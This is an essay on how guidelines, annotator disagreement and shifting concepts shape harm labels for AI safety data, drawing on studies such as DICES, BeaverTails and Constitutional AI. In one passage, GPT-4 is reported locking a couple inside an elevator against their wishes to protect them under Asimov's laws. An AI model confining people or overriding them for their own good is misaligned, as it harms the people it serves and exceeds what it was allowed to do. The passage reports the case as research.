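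The intended concept depends on whether annotators report their own opinions or apply a written policy. An annotator can say whether they find a post hateful even when the post divides people, but a policy determines what is forbidden only in the cases it covers. When annotators applying a policy disagree, an annotator has made a mistake or the policy is unclear, and either can be fixed. In a survey of opinions, disagreement may be what the researchers want to record, but it is hard to tell apart from carelessness.

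Röttger's team tested the difference by randomly assigning 60 annotators to three groups of 20 and having each group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Does it meet the criteria for hate speech? (with detailed guidelines) | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Does it meet the criteria for hate speech? (with a short definition only) | 72.5% | 0.15 |

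Fleiss' kappa corrects for chance agreement. It is (P − C)/(1 − C), where P is the share of pairs of labels that agree and C is the share that would agree by chance. The figures for the first group imply that about 80% of its labels were the same. Two people answering at random in those proportions would agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, so the group's 73.9% agreement is only about a fifth of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

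The third group was given a short definition and asked to apply it, but its members agreed with each other no more than people who were just giving their opinions. They also disagreed about much the same posts. So the short definition had almost no effect, and the second group improved because of the detail in its guidelines. This was one task with one set of guidelines, but the difference is large.

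The detailed guidelines made annotators consistent, but not necessarily right. Annotators who all followed a dictionary definition of "pedestrian" would consistently exclude wheelchair users. Röttger and colleagues argue that a written policy at least lets outsiders see and challenge the view behind the labels. They also admit that no guideline covers every case, so annotators must use their own judgment in the gaps. Long guidelines also require training and time to look things up. In 2021, a whistleblower leaked guidelines for Facebook's moderators that were 300 pages long.

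They consider not choosing the worst option. Annotators then follow partly the instructions and partly their own views, so the labels neither measure opinion nor apply a policy.

### Asking for facts instead of verdicts

A developer can make a policy easier to apply by replacing its judgments with facts that annotators can check. To find answers that break a rule against helping burglars, a developer might ask annotators whether each answer explains how to open a lock, and count every yes as a violation.

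*Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) found that people label the same objects differently when asked about facts than when asked whether those facts break a rule. Developers often assume that the two questions are interchangeable. Using models trained on the factual labels to judge violations introduced "a notable measurement error".

The lock example suggests one way this could happen. Annotators who must decide whether an answer breaks the rule might excuse advice to a person locked out of their own home, while annotators who only have to say whether the answer describes how to open a lock have no reason to consider the person's situation. Neither group has made a mistake, and the annotators within each group might agree almost perfectly. The error comes from treating answers to one question as answers to the other. Making a guideline more factual can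 therefore improve agreement while moving the labels further from the intended concept.

### Instructions for "harmful"

Early instructions for labeling harmful answers were very short. In 2022, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained an assistant on people's comparisons of its answers, and mostly let those people decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. They were testing a training method and did not set out to define either word. But the model learned a blend of its annotators' opinions as though it were a single standard, which is the undecided middle that Röttger's group warned about.

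Later that year, the company introduced Constitutional AI, which replaces most human judgments about harm with a model's judgments under written principles. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes its two phases. In the first, a model answers potentially harmful requests, a copy of it criticizes each answer against a randomly picked principle, and the model revises the answer. Developers then train a new model on the revisions. In the second, a judge model compares pairs of answers and chooses the one that better follows a randomly picked principle, and developers use these choices as rewards.

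The constitution is therefore a labeling guideline, and the judge model is the annotator. Each comparison uses one principle, so the label can depend on which principle is used. Under one of them, the judge must choose the response that is "less risky for humanity in the long run", and it is hard to see how that would help it choose between two answers about painkillers.

Anthropic also asked the public how an AI should behave. About 1,000 American adults submitted over 1,100 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes on them. Some wanted an AI that accepts people of every race, religion and sexual orientation, while others wanted one that wasn't trained on the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion. The developers filtered the proposals, but He and colleagues found that several conflicts remained. They compare this to legislation, except that lawmakers leave records of their debates,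 which courts can consult when a law is unclear.

By 2026, the instructions had become much longer. In January, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, its assistant, that mostly explains the reasons for its guidance. On harm, the company asks Claude to weigh factors such as how likely and severe the harm is and how much difference Claude's help would make. It also suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might send a given message and choose the best reply to all of them. This helps with requests such as the question about painkillers, whose wording doesn't reveal who is asking. OpenAI's counterpart, the Model Spec, is also long and illustrates many of its rules with examples.

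### Whether judges agree on what a rule requires

He and colleagues begin with an example in which they told GPT-4, an OpenAI model, to operate an elevator under Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human or to let one come to harm through inaction. After a passenger mentioned a lockdown because of a deadly virus, a couple insisted on going down to the lobby, and the model's response was to lock them in the elevator for their own safety. Asimov's laws state which law takes priority, but that didn't help because the difficulty was deciding what counts as harm.

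To measure how common such doubts are, the group turned 56 principles from Claude's 2023 constitution into rules of the form "Your response must ...". Five open models, with 27 to 70 billion parameters, judged whether the replies in 1,000 real chatbot conversations followed each rule. For each conversation, the group calculated the entropy of the verdicts, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of judges giving each verdict. H is 0 if all five agree, 0.72 if they split four to one, and 0.97 if they split three to two.

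For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two of those rules, the share was over 85%. One requires a response to "clearly recognize" a right to equality and fair treatment, and the other requires it to show a desire only for humanity's benefit.

The 85% figure may exaggerate the disagreement, because a single odd judge out of five is enough to produce it. The rewording probably contributed too. Anthropic wrote the principles for choosing between two answers, and one answer can support equality more than another even if neither says much about it. When the same principle is reworded as an absolute requirement, it doesn't settle whether a reply about spreadsheets has to recognize a right to equality, so a judge can take silence as either compliance or a violation. The experiment shows that models read such rules differently,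 but it probably overstates how often they would disagree when using the original principles.

The group then took the five rules with the highest entropy and had the judges read them using one of 12 strategies adapted from law, such as reading the rule narrowly by its text or broadly by its purpose. Judges with no prescribed strategy had the highest or nearly the highest entropy on all five rules, so a shared strategy did help. Many strategies worked for a rule about not making assumptions about the user, but only a few worked for the rule about humanity's benefit. Without a prescribed strategy, all five models leaned toward broad readings overall, although most read a rule about being ethical and avoiding toxicity narrowly.

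### What rewording a rule changes

In another experiment, He's group reworded the rules while using the same 12 strategies for reading them. They used a different set of five rules and had a single judge model apply each one using all 12 strategies. A second model proposed new wordings, and the group kept those that brought the 12 verdicts closer together. They then tested the reworded rules on 5,000 other conversations.

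| Subject of the rule | Original: the response must ... | Revised: the response must ... | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torture, slavery, cruelty | discourage and oppose | not promote or condone | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Privacy, reputation, property | respect | not infringe upon | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Freedom of thought and expression | respect the right | not contain content that violates the right | 0.317 | 0.051 |
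| Threats to humanity | minimize | prioritize actions that reduce | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Long-term risks | minimize | prioritize actions that reduce | 0.337 | 0.016 |

If one of 12 readings of a conversation differs from the rest, the entropy is 0.41. The average under the original rule about threats to humanity was about that high, as if one reading had differed in every conversation. After the revision, the average was what it would be if one reading had differed in about 8% of conversations and all 12 had agreed in the rest.

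These small edits produced large improvements. In the first three rows, each edit replaced a requirement with a prohibition. A pasta recipe neither discourages nor promotes torture, so under a literal reading it breaks the original rule but satisfies the revised one. Seven people compared the old and new wordings, and most saw no substantial change in meaning for the revisions in the table. They may have been right about what Anthropic wanted, since it presumably never wanted recipes to denounce torture. In that case, the revision brought the text closer to the intended concept. But if a developer did want responses to actively oppose torture, the revision would have removed that requirement, and the entropy would have improved just as much.

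Low entropy alone is easy to achieve, because every judge would agree under the rule "any response is acceptable". He's group guarded against this with the human check and, in one version of the method, a penalty for changing too much of the text. They acknowledge that better consistency doesn't guarantee a match with what the rule's author intended. The test used one model, so it shows only that the model's verdicts became less sensitive to the reading strategy. It doesn't show whether different models would agree more about the revised rules.

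### Several principles at once

Real guidelines contain many rules, and someone has to combine them. Suppose a constitution has three principles favoring accurate, short and polite answers. Answer A is more accurate, while B is shorter and more polite. B wins if each principle gets one vote, but A wins if accuracy comes first. Both procedures follow the constitution, since it has no rule for combining its principles.

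Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, measured how much this matters. They worked in the opposite direction from Anthropic, starting with people's choices between pairs of answers and having language models write principles to explain them. They then used the same principles to predict new choices in different ways, including showing a language model the whole list and asking which answer was better, and having a model apply each principle separately and taking a majority vote.

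The two procedures agreed on 73% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. After the researchers filtered out weak principles and rewrote unclear ones, agreement rose to 78%. With the original principles, the language model predicted people's choices better than the majority vote did (64.5% against 60.7%), but with the improved principles the two were nearly equal (65.5% and 64.6%). Clifford and colleagues infer that the model had been filling gaps in the original list with its own preferences. If so, some of the constitution's apparent success was due to the model.

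The group also had different models apply a single principle to the same pair of answers. When two models agreed that the principle was relevant, they favored the same answer about 72% of the time. A model that repeated the task agreed with its own earlier verdict only about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreement between models therefore reflects each model's own inconsistency rather than different understandings of the principle, and only about eight percentage points come from differences between models.

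Neither study tested the long documents of 2026. Clifford's constitutions were lists of short principles that models had extracted from data, and many didn't rank them. A document that ranks its principles and explains their purpose should leave less for the judge to fill in. But it also contains many more sentences for the judge to interpret, and these experiments can't show which effect is larger.

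### Rules for reading rules

According to an old argument, no amount of writing could remove the problem. Someone must interpret a guideline's words before it can apply to a case. If the interpretation comes from another rule, that rule also contains general words, as Hart noted. If it comes from examples, they fit more than one interpretation, which is the problem the guideline was supposed to solve. Delseny's group encountered this regress in the dictionary, and Kripke's skeptic relies on it. Lawyers accept the argument's first step. He et al. quote the maxim that "every application of a text to particular circumstances entails interpretation".

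A common reply, which goes back to Wittgenstein, is that following a rule can't always involve interpreting it, because then nobody could ever follow one. People who have learned a practice together go on in the same way without consulting a further rule. An annotator checking whether both legs are on the same side of a bicycle doesn't ask for a definition of "leg". On this view, explanations end when people no longer need them, even though a skeptic could always ask for another. This view would predict high agreement, such as the 94% in Röttger's second group, even though those guidelines also used words that someone could have disputed.

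The reply explains how people can agree, but it doesn't show that they have agreed on the right thing. It also leaves open the cases the practice doesn't cover, such as those of open texture. And it works only if annotators share the practice. Language models share much of it because they learned from human writing, but the couple in the elevator would have been safer if the operator had shared more of it.

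The regress is therefore a bigger problem for some guidelines than for others. "Both legs on the same side" works because people agree more readily about where someone's legs are than about when that person becomes a cyclist. "Inhuman or degrading treatment" is no easier to apply than "harmful", so putting it in a guideline mostly moves the disagreement from one term to the other. A guideline writer can look for words that are easier to apply, but the easiest ones describe plain facts, and Balagopalan's group found that labels of fact differ from labels of violation.

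Courts also keep interpretations steady by following earlier decisions. Annotators usually can't, because, as *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out, they don't normally record which part of a guideline they relied on for each example. The paper proposes storing the relevant guidelines with every label, as an earlier project on antisemitism had done. Later annotators could then look up how their predecessors had applied a rule, though they would still have to decide whether the new case was similar enough to the old one.

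## Why annotators disagree about what is harmful

Two annotators can follow the same guideline and still label the same answer differently. Developers usually settle the disagreement by majority vote. Whether this brings the labels closer to the intended concept depends on why the annotators disagreed, and developers can't learn that from the vote.

### Three sources of disagreement

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, distinguish three reasons why annotators give different safety labels.

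Annotators sometimes disagree because one of them misunderstood the task or made a slip. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a racist joke and the chatbot politely declines. Annotators are supposed to judge whether the chatbot's reply is safe, but one judges the whole conversation and marks it unsafe. Clearer instructions, training and quality checks can fix this.

Annotators also disagree because they can read the policy in two ways. A ban on "offensive language" leaves unclear whether an assistant may quote a slur to explain its history to a student. Neither reading is a mistake, so more training for annotators won't help, and the policy's owner has to add a sentence to clarify it.

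Annotators may also hold different values, as the two sides did in the dispute over the comic sketch about a religion's founder. A ruling can settle which label they use, but someone first has to decide whose view the label should follow.

The last two sources of disagreement, ambiguous policy and differing values, are hard to separate, as Oesterling's group concedes. Whoever writes the missing sentence about slurs has to weigh the student's education against another reader's distress, which is a value judgment. It helps to ask separately whether an extra sentence would make the labels agree and whether the annotators would accept that sentence as right. If both answers are yes, the disagreement came only from the policy's wording. If the labels would agree but half the annotators would object to the sentence, the policy was ambiguous and the annotators' values also differ.

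### Agreement beyond chance

A developer needs to know how much annotators disagree before asking why. The raw share of matching labels can be misleading if one label is much more common than the other, because annotators will often match by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement between two annotators, and Fleiss' kappa makes a similar correction for larger groups.

Suppose one annotator calls 20 of 100 answers harmful, another calls 30 harmful, and they agree on 80. If they had assigned labels at random at those rates, both would have said "harmful" for 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of the answers and "harmless" for 0.8 × 0.7 = 56%. Chance agreement is therefore 62%, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.62)/(1 − 0.62), or about 0.47.

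Krippendorff's alpha is α = 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected if all the labels were shuffled among the items. It works with any number of annotators and with missing labels. On a rating scale, it can count 1 against 5 as a bigger disagreement than 4 against 5. By Krippendorff's rule of thumb, data with an alpha below 0.67 are too unreliable to draw conclusions from.

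In *AnimalFarm*, Chu, Leng and colleagues (2026) used image generators to produce 13,124 pictures in which cats, pigs and other characters replaced people in scenes built on racist or religious stereotypes. Annotators labeled each picture as hateful or not. The first two annotators agreed on 96.0% of the pictures, but alpha was only 0.562.

The chance agreement follows from these figures. The two annotators split on 521 pictures, so D_o = 521/13,124 = 0.0397. Rearranging the formula gives

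D_e = D_o/(1 − α) = 0.0397/0.438 = 0.091.

Labels shuffled at random would have agreed on about 91% of the pictures. Chance agreement was so high because the prompts were written to produce hateful pictures, and nearly all the pictures were labeled hateful.

A third annotator settled each split between the first two, labeling 345 of these pictures hateful. The published final total was 12,584 hateful pictures, so both of the first two annotators had called the other 12,239 hateful.

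| Labels from the first two annotators | Pictures |
|---|---|
| Both "hateful" | 12,239 |
| One of each | 521 |
| Both "not hateful" | 364 |

Of the 885 pictures that at least one of the two annotators called not hateful, both called only 364 (41%) not hateful. They agreed poorly about these exceptions, which a detector needs to learn where "hateful" stops.

Alpha depends on the mix of pictures as well as the annotators. If half the pictures had been harmless, the same 4% rate of disagreement would have given an alpha of 0.92. A low alpha also doesn't show why annotators disagreed, so Chu and colleagues had to look at the pictures to find out. Most disagreements came from ambiguous cues, such as a choice of color or clothing, while annotators rarely disagreed about a noose. The annotators had also seen the original human version of each scene or its prompt, so people who saw only the pictures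 might have agreed less.

### How often safety labels differ

BeaverTails is a widely used collection of questions and language model answers, with each answer labeled safe or unsafe. Oesterling and colleagues had five language models, released in 2024 and 2025, relabel its answers about drugs, weapons and banned substances. Pairs of models disagreed on 10–20% of the answers. The group suggests that 3,000 to 6,000 BeaverTails labels could change if new people relabeled the collection, but this estimate extrapolates from models to people and from one topic to all the others. BeaverTails also comes without detailed guidelines, so the new labels depended largely on each model's own standard for what is unsafe.

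*Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger figure for prompts from WildGuardMix, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts. Six university students relabeled 1,275 of them, and their labels differed from the originals in 27.5% of cases, with 15.2% changing from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. This rate doesn't apply to the whole collection, because the researchers picked prompts that a set of classifiers gave a 35–65% chance of being harmful.

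Not all of these changes corrected errors. When several students labeled the same prompt, their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.55. If safe and harmful labels were about equally common, two students would agree on about 78% of prompts, so a second student would have changed about 22% of the first one's labels. Training on the new labels still improved the classifier slightly, raising its F1 score from 0.800 to 0.811. F1 combines the share of harmful prompts the classifier catches with the share of prompts it flags that are harmful.

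Annotators can disagree even after their guidelines have been tested and revised. Ke, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?*, had ten professional annotators try out the guidelines for seven tasks on about 50 items each, then answered their questions and revised the guidelines. Five annotators then labeled each of 1,500 items per task. Agreement (Fleiss' kappa) still ranged from 0.39, for a yes-or-no judgment about medical privacy, to 0.84, for sorting billing scenarios into 31 classes. These tasks weren't about harmful answers, and without kappas from before the revision, we can't tell how much it helped.

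*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) examines disagreement about safety, using conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. In the part of the dataset with the most labels per conversation, 123 raters in the United States, recruited across age and racial groups, each judged the chatbot's last reply in all 350 conversations. The team removed 19 raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Of the remaining 36,400 labels, just over 60% were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

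Each of these labels combines the answers to 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy. A single "yes" makes the label "unsafe", so even a low error rate on each question can produce many wrong labels. A rater who wrongly answered "yes" 2% of the time, independently on each question, would call 28% of harmless conversations unsafe.

Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, analyzed the full dataset of 1,340 conversations and 252 raters from the United States and India. Their statistical model separated differences between individual raters and conversations from differences between demographic groups. Race and gender together predicted labels in ways that neither did alone, particularly among South Asian and East Asian women. Indigenous and South Asian raters responded especially strongly to how harmful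 a conversation was. Only ten raters were Indigenous, however, so a few individuals could have produced the result for that group.

The same paper describes one divisive conversation. A user writes "let's look for the lynching tree", and the chatbot replies "Great!" and promises to be there when the user returns. Of 104 raters, 61 called this unsafe, 35 called it safe, and 8 were unsure. Among the 23 Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. The researchers suggest that the long history of racist violence against Black Americans explains the gap. That is plausible, but one example is weak evidence for a difference between groups, because a gap this large would turn up by chance in several of 350 conversations. The analysis of all the ratings is stronger evidence.

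### Three psychiatrists and one rubric

A natural response to disagreement is to ask experts. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 answers from four language models. The researchers wrote the prompts to sound like messages from users with problems such as suicidal thoughts, delusions or compulsions. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes reviewing the rating scales and practicing together. Each then scored every answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written it.

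The study measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in the scores that comes from differences between the answers and not from the raters. Values below 0.40 conventionally count as poor. The correlations for the eight factors ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and even when all three psychiatrists' scores were averaged, the correlation for the best factor was only 0.556. The psychiatrists disagreed more about answers that risked supporting suicidal thoughts than about those that risked punishing behavior related to ADHD, which has less prescriptive guidelines.

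Raters agreed least on "boundaries and ethical disclaimers", or how clearly an answer states the limits of what an AI can do, with an alpha of −0.203. A negative alpha means that raters disagree more than they would if their scores were shuffled. This can happen even if no one ranks the answers in reverse. If one rater always gives 4 and another always gives 2, they disagree on every answer, but two scores drawn at random from the pool differ only about half the time, so alpha is about −1.

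One psychiatrist, Rater C, gave a 2 to 332 of 360 answers, while Rater A gave 3s, 4s and 5s. In interviews afterward, Rater C explained that an answer earned a high score only if it explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Rater A was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

Jafari and colleagues consider this disagreement a conflict of values that no further training would resolve. It also looks like the result of an ambiguous policy, because adding one line to the rubric, such as "give at most 2 if the answer doesn't state that it comes from an AI", would have brought the scores much closer together. The psychiatrists could have applied that line without agreeing with it. The researchers could have made the scores more consistent, but only by choosing between two defensible views of what an AI owes its users.

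The results may overstate the problem for reward models, which usually learn from comparisons. A psychiatrist who scores every answer a point lower than a colleague still prefers the same answer in each pair, but this version of the intraclass correlation counts that constant difference as disagreement. Comparisons would not remove all the disagreement, since Rater C's scores for boundaries hardly distinguished between answers. Three psychiatrists trained in the United States also can't represent the whole profession.

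### Inferring each annotator's rule

Interviews are expensive, and people often can't report accurately how they made a decision. Oesterling's group instead tries to infer each annotator's standard from the labels alone, using what it calls Annotator Policy Models. The method has four steps:

1. A language model goes through a dataset and lists words and phrases that bear on safety. The researchers remove near-duplicates and merge related items, so that "bullets" and "gunpowder" become "ammunition". For BeaverTails, this left 483 features.
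2. Another program marks which features each text contains, about ten on average. The features record what a text mentions, not whether it is harmful, so every annotator's rule starts from the same description.
3. For each annotator, the researchers fit a simple rule that predicts the labels from the features. One version adds up weights. The other is a list of combinations, such as "names a drug and gives a dose", any of which makes a text unsafe. Features can count only toward "unsafe", and a text with no incriminating features is safe by default.
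4. The researchers compare two annotators' rules and look for features or combinations that only one of them contains.

The group created two artificial annotators by telling a language model to treat weapons as safe ("Alice") or drugs as safe ("Bob"). Alice's rule correctly relied on drugs and Bob's on weapons. This test was easy because the planted difference was large and the texts were all about drugs, weapons and banned substances. In a harder test, the group edited texts to remove the features behind an "unsafe" prediction. The model annotators often changed their labels to "safe" too, although some edits only added a disclaimer that the text was fictional.

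The group then fitted a rule to each human rater in DICES and compared it with one fitted to safety experts' labels. Some raters had marked harmless replies as unsafe because the user had been hostile, which suggests that they misunderstood the task. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user, or when it asked friendly follow-up questions about a harmful topic. Oesterling and colleagues attribute both objections to an ambiguous policy. The objections could equally reflect a difference in values, since some people think that failing to object to a bigoted remark condones it.

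Rules fitted to each group's majority labels also differed. In one conversation, a user insisted that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot responded kindly and moved on to Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to consider this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it.

The rules only roughly approximate the annotators' labels. On BeaverTails, they mispredicted 17–29% of each model annotator's labels, while pairs of these annotators disagreed on only 10–20% of the texts. A rule's errors can therefore outnumber the disagreements it is supposed to explain. Comparing two rules can still work if both make the same errors, as Alice's and Bob's may have. The version that lists combinations also missed 22–53% of the BeaverTails answers that the model annotators called unsafe.

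Each rule is itself a concept learned from a finite set of labels, so several rules can fit the same annotator, and a difference between two rules doesn't always mean that two annotators differ. In a comparison of White raters with others, many of the rules unique to one group were alternative ways of identifying conversations that both groups called unsafe.

The DICES analysis also used all 123 raters, apparently including the 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues had removed, so some of what look like misunderstandings may be careless rating. Even an accurate rule would show only which conversations an annotator calls unsafe, not whether they do so from a misreading or from conviction.

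### Noise or information

The traditional view is that disagreement is noise. If each annotator is right 70% of the time and they err independently, a majority of five is right 84% of the time, and a larger panel is right even more often. This argument assumes that every item has a correct label and that annotators don't share the same mistakes.

Some disagreement behaves like noise. In a talk reported by AIhub, Lora Aroyo described how the number of DICES raters affects apparent ambiguity. With fewer than 20 raters, at least about 40% of conversations had no clear consensus. With all 123, the figure was about 20%. Roughly half of the conversations that looked divisive to a small panel therefore looked that way because of who happened to be on it. The rest still divided 123 people almost evenly, and adding more raters would probably not change that.

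Those who regard disagreement as information point out that it follows patterns. Groups of raters differ, and Rater C was consistently stricter than Rater A, with a stated reason. Random slips wouldn't produce these patterns, but a difference in values isn't the only other explanation. Raters who judge the user instead of the chatbot also err consistently, so a pattern doesn't show that the minority has a view worth keeping. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that separating sincere disagreement from error needs more work.

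A useful check would be to give the same raters the same items again some weeks later. Slips would mostly disappear or turn up on other items, while convictions and misreadings would stay, provided the raters' standards hadn't changed. Showing raters the instructions again and asking whether they stand by their labels would then help separate misreadings from convictions. The psychiatrists rated each answer only once, so the study can't show how often they would have disagreed with themselves. The interviews partly make up for this, since Rater C described the standard behind the low scores and still defended it.

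### What one split conversation teaches

How a developer combines the labels determines what a model learns from this disagreement. The conversation about the lynching tree shows how the main methods differ.

| Method | Label for the conversation | What a model can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of all 104 raters | Unsafe | The reply is unsafe, exactly as if all 104 had agreed |
| Majority of 5 random raters | Unsafe about two times in three | The view of whichever panel the developer happened to draw |
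| Expert decision | Whatever the expert decides | The expert's standard |
| Distribution of labels | 59% unsafe, 34% safe, 8% unsure | How divided this group of raters was |
| Chosen jury | Depends on the jurors | The likely verdict of those particular people |

The second row is closest to ordinary practice, because most projects use only three to five raters per item. If the developer drew a new panel of five for each of many similar conversations, about a third of those conversations would enter the training set labeled as not unsafe, for no reason visible in the text.

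Expert decisions are consistent if one expert makes them all, but they can differ greatly from the crowd's. In DICES, the expert label and the crowd's majority disagreed on 34% of the 350 conversations. In 30% of all conversations, the expert called the reply unsafe and the crowd called it safe, while the reverse happened in 4%. Raters mistakenly blaming the chatbot for the user's words can't explain this difference, because that mistake would make the crowd stricter than the expert.

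Whether the experts' judgments should prevail depends on what the labels are for. The DICES experts also write guidelines for raters, so they are well placed to say how the company's policy applies, which matters if the labels are meant to be prescriptive. But this gives them no special authority over what the public finds harmful. No policy settled the psychiatrists' disagreement, so a final decision would have meant overruling either Rater A or Rater C. Averaging their scores, a 4 and a 2, would have produced a 3, which neither of them thought right.

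Keeping the distribution of raters' labels avoids that choice during labeling. The developer trains the model to output probabilities and measures its loss as −(0.59 log p₁ + 0.34 log p₂ + 0.08 log p₃), where p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the model's probabilities for "unsafe", "safe" and "unsure". The loss is lowest when these probabilities match the raters' shares, whereas training on the majority label pushes p₁ toward 1. The developer can then decide openly whether to block replies that 30% of people would call unsafe, or only those that 60% would. But the shares depend on who was in the rater pool, and they give careless ratings the same weight as careful ones.

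In jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, a model learns to predict how each rater would label a new item, and the developer explicitly chooses whose predicted labels to count. If jurors voted in the same proportions as the raters of this conversation, a jury of twelve Black raters would cast about eight votes for "unsafe", a jury of twelve White raters would cast about four, and a jury with six of each would split almost evenly. Choosing jurors by race alone would still hide a lot of disagreement within each group, since seven of the 23 Black raters did not call the reply unsafe and nine of the 25 White raters did.

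Oesterling and colleagues suggest another way to protect minorities: adding each underrepresented group's distinctive rules to the majority's. The combined policy would flag any reply that one of those rules marks as unsafe. Because their rules can only make a text count as less safe, this protects people who think the majority is too permissive but not those who think it is too strict. Someone who wants an assistant to write the comic sketch could not add a rule that allows it.

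## How concepts and labels change over time

Annotators can disagree with their own earlier labels as well as with each other. In a dataset that a company builds over several years, the same label may therefore reflect several standards. The trained model is then used to classify cases from even later years.

### New cases and new answers

The probability of meeting a case x with the label y is

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y|x),

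where P(x) is how often the case turns up and P(y|x) is how likely it is to have the label when it does. If only P(x) changes, the old labels stay correct, and the developer needs more examples of whatever has become common, as when safety examples taken from chats did not cover a model's use of software tools. If P(y|x) changes, some old labels contradict the new ones. This is concept drift in the narrow sense, and it can happen because the world changes, because a community changes its standard, or because an individual annotator does.

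| What changes | Pedestrian | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| The cases that arrive, P(x) | Rental companies put electric scooters on the streets | Users start asking about a new drug |
| The world, and so P(y\|x) | Most scooters in photographs now have motors | A slang word becomes a code for an illegal drug |
| The community's standard | Legislators extend the definition to electric scooters | People come to count insults as harm |
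| One annotator's standard | An annotator gets tired of checking for motors | An annotator who rarely sees threats starts flagging rudeness |

The second row is the least obvious. California's legal definition of a pedestrian covers people on human-powered scooters but apparently not those on electric ones, and a photograph often doesn't show which kind it is. If 5% of scooters have motors, the rider in such a photograph has a 95% chance of being a pedestrian. If 80% have motors, the chance is 20%. The right label for the same image therefore changes as electric scooters become more common, even though the definition stays the same.

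Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, use "aggression" as an example of how a community's standard can change. A 1960 dictionary defined it as an unprovoked attack or invasion, but today the concept can include making too little eye contact or asking people where they are from. Some people see such changes as political correctness and others see them as moral progress. Levari and colleagues take no side. They studied what makes concepts expand and found that a change in how often different examples appear, P(x), can be enough to change how people label a given example, P(y|x).

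### When clear cases become rare

In one experiment, participants saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colors ranging from very purple to very blue, and decided whether each was blue. For one group, half the dots came from the blue half of the range throughout. For the other group, that share was 50% for the first 200 dots, then fell in steps to 6%. The first group judged each color the same way at the end as at the beginning. The second group began calling dots blue that they had earlier said were not blue.

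The researchers then varied the experiment. The numbers of people in the table include the comparison groups.

| Items | People | What was new | Effect on the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dots | 21 | The original experiment | Widened |
| Dots | 39 | A warning that blue dots would become rarer | Widened |
| Dots | 91 | Instructions to be consistent, for some with a prize | Widened |
| Dots | 37 | A sudden drop from 50% to 6%, for some | Widened about equally |
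| Dots | 22 | Blue dots became more common | Narrowed |
| Faces | 48 | Threatening faces became rarer | Widened |
| Research proposals | 84 | Unethical proposals fell from 33% to 4% | Widened |

In the last experiment, participants acted as members of an ethics board. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that causes itching and tell them it was a remedy for itching. As clearly unethical proposals became rare, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

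The payment was a weak test of whether people can resist the effect, because it was only a $10 prize for each of the five most consistent participants. In the study's statistical model, the group that could win the prize shifted less than people given no instructions, while the group only told to be consistent shifted slightly more. Telling annotators to be consistent in a labeling guideline therefore probably won't help. All the participants in these seven experiments were Harvard students, and each experiment was short, so the effect could be quite different in size among professional annotators.

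One explanation is that people judge an item partly by its rank among those they have recently seen. A dot in the middle of the range is bluer than 50% of the others at first, but bluer than 94% once only 6% come from the blue half. *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (Albrecht and Spektor, 2025) cites a later finding by Levari that supports this explanation. Adding more extreme examples of the rare category, so that ambiguous items kept their rank, reduced or removed the effect.

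An effect like this could hide progress in safety training. Suppose annotators check 1,000 of a model's answers each week. At first, 300 are clearly harmful, 200 are borderline and 500 are harmless. The annotators flag all the clearly harmful answers and 20% of the borderline ones, for a total of 340. After more training, only 50 answers are clearly harmful and 200 are borderline, but the annotators now flag 60% of the borderline ones. They report 170 harmful answers, but by their old standard they would have reported 90.

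### Why rare targets sometimes narrow a label

In research on airport security, by contrast, people who search X-ray images of luggage for weapons miss a larger share of them when weapons are rare, and become less willing to call an ambiguous object a weapon. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, found that the direction in which a concept shifts can depend on whether people learn after each answer if they were right. They repeated the dot experiment online, cutting the share of blue dots from 50% to 10%. Each person did the task once with feedback and once without. Across the 51 people whose data they analyzed, the concept of "blue" narrowed with feedback and widened without it.

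Their explanation is that people monitor different things depending on whether they get feedback. Suppose someone misjudges a tenth of the blue dots and a tenth of the others. If 50 of 100 dots are blue, this person answers "blue" 50 times and makes ten mistakes, five in each direction. If only ten are blue, the same error rates lead to 18 "blue" answers, with one missed blue dot and nine false alarms. Without feedback, the person may notice only that they are saying "blue" less often, suspect they have become too strict, and compensate. With feedback, they notice that nearly all their mistakes are false alarms and become more cautious about answering "blue".

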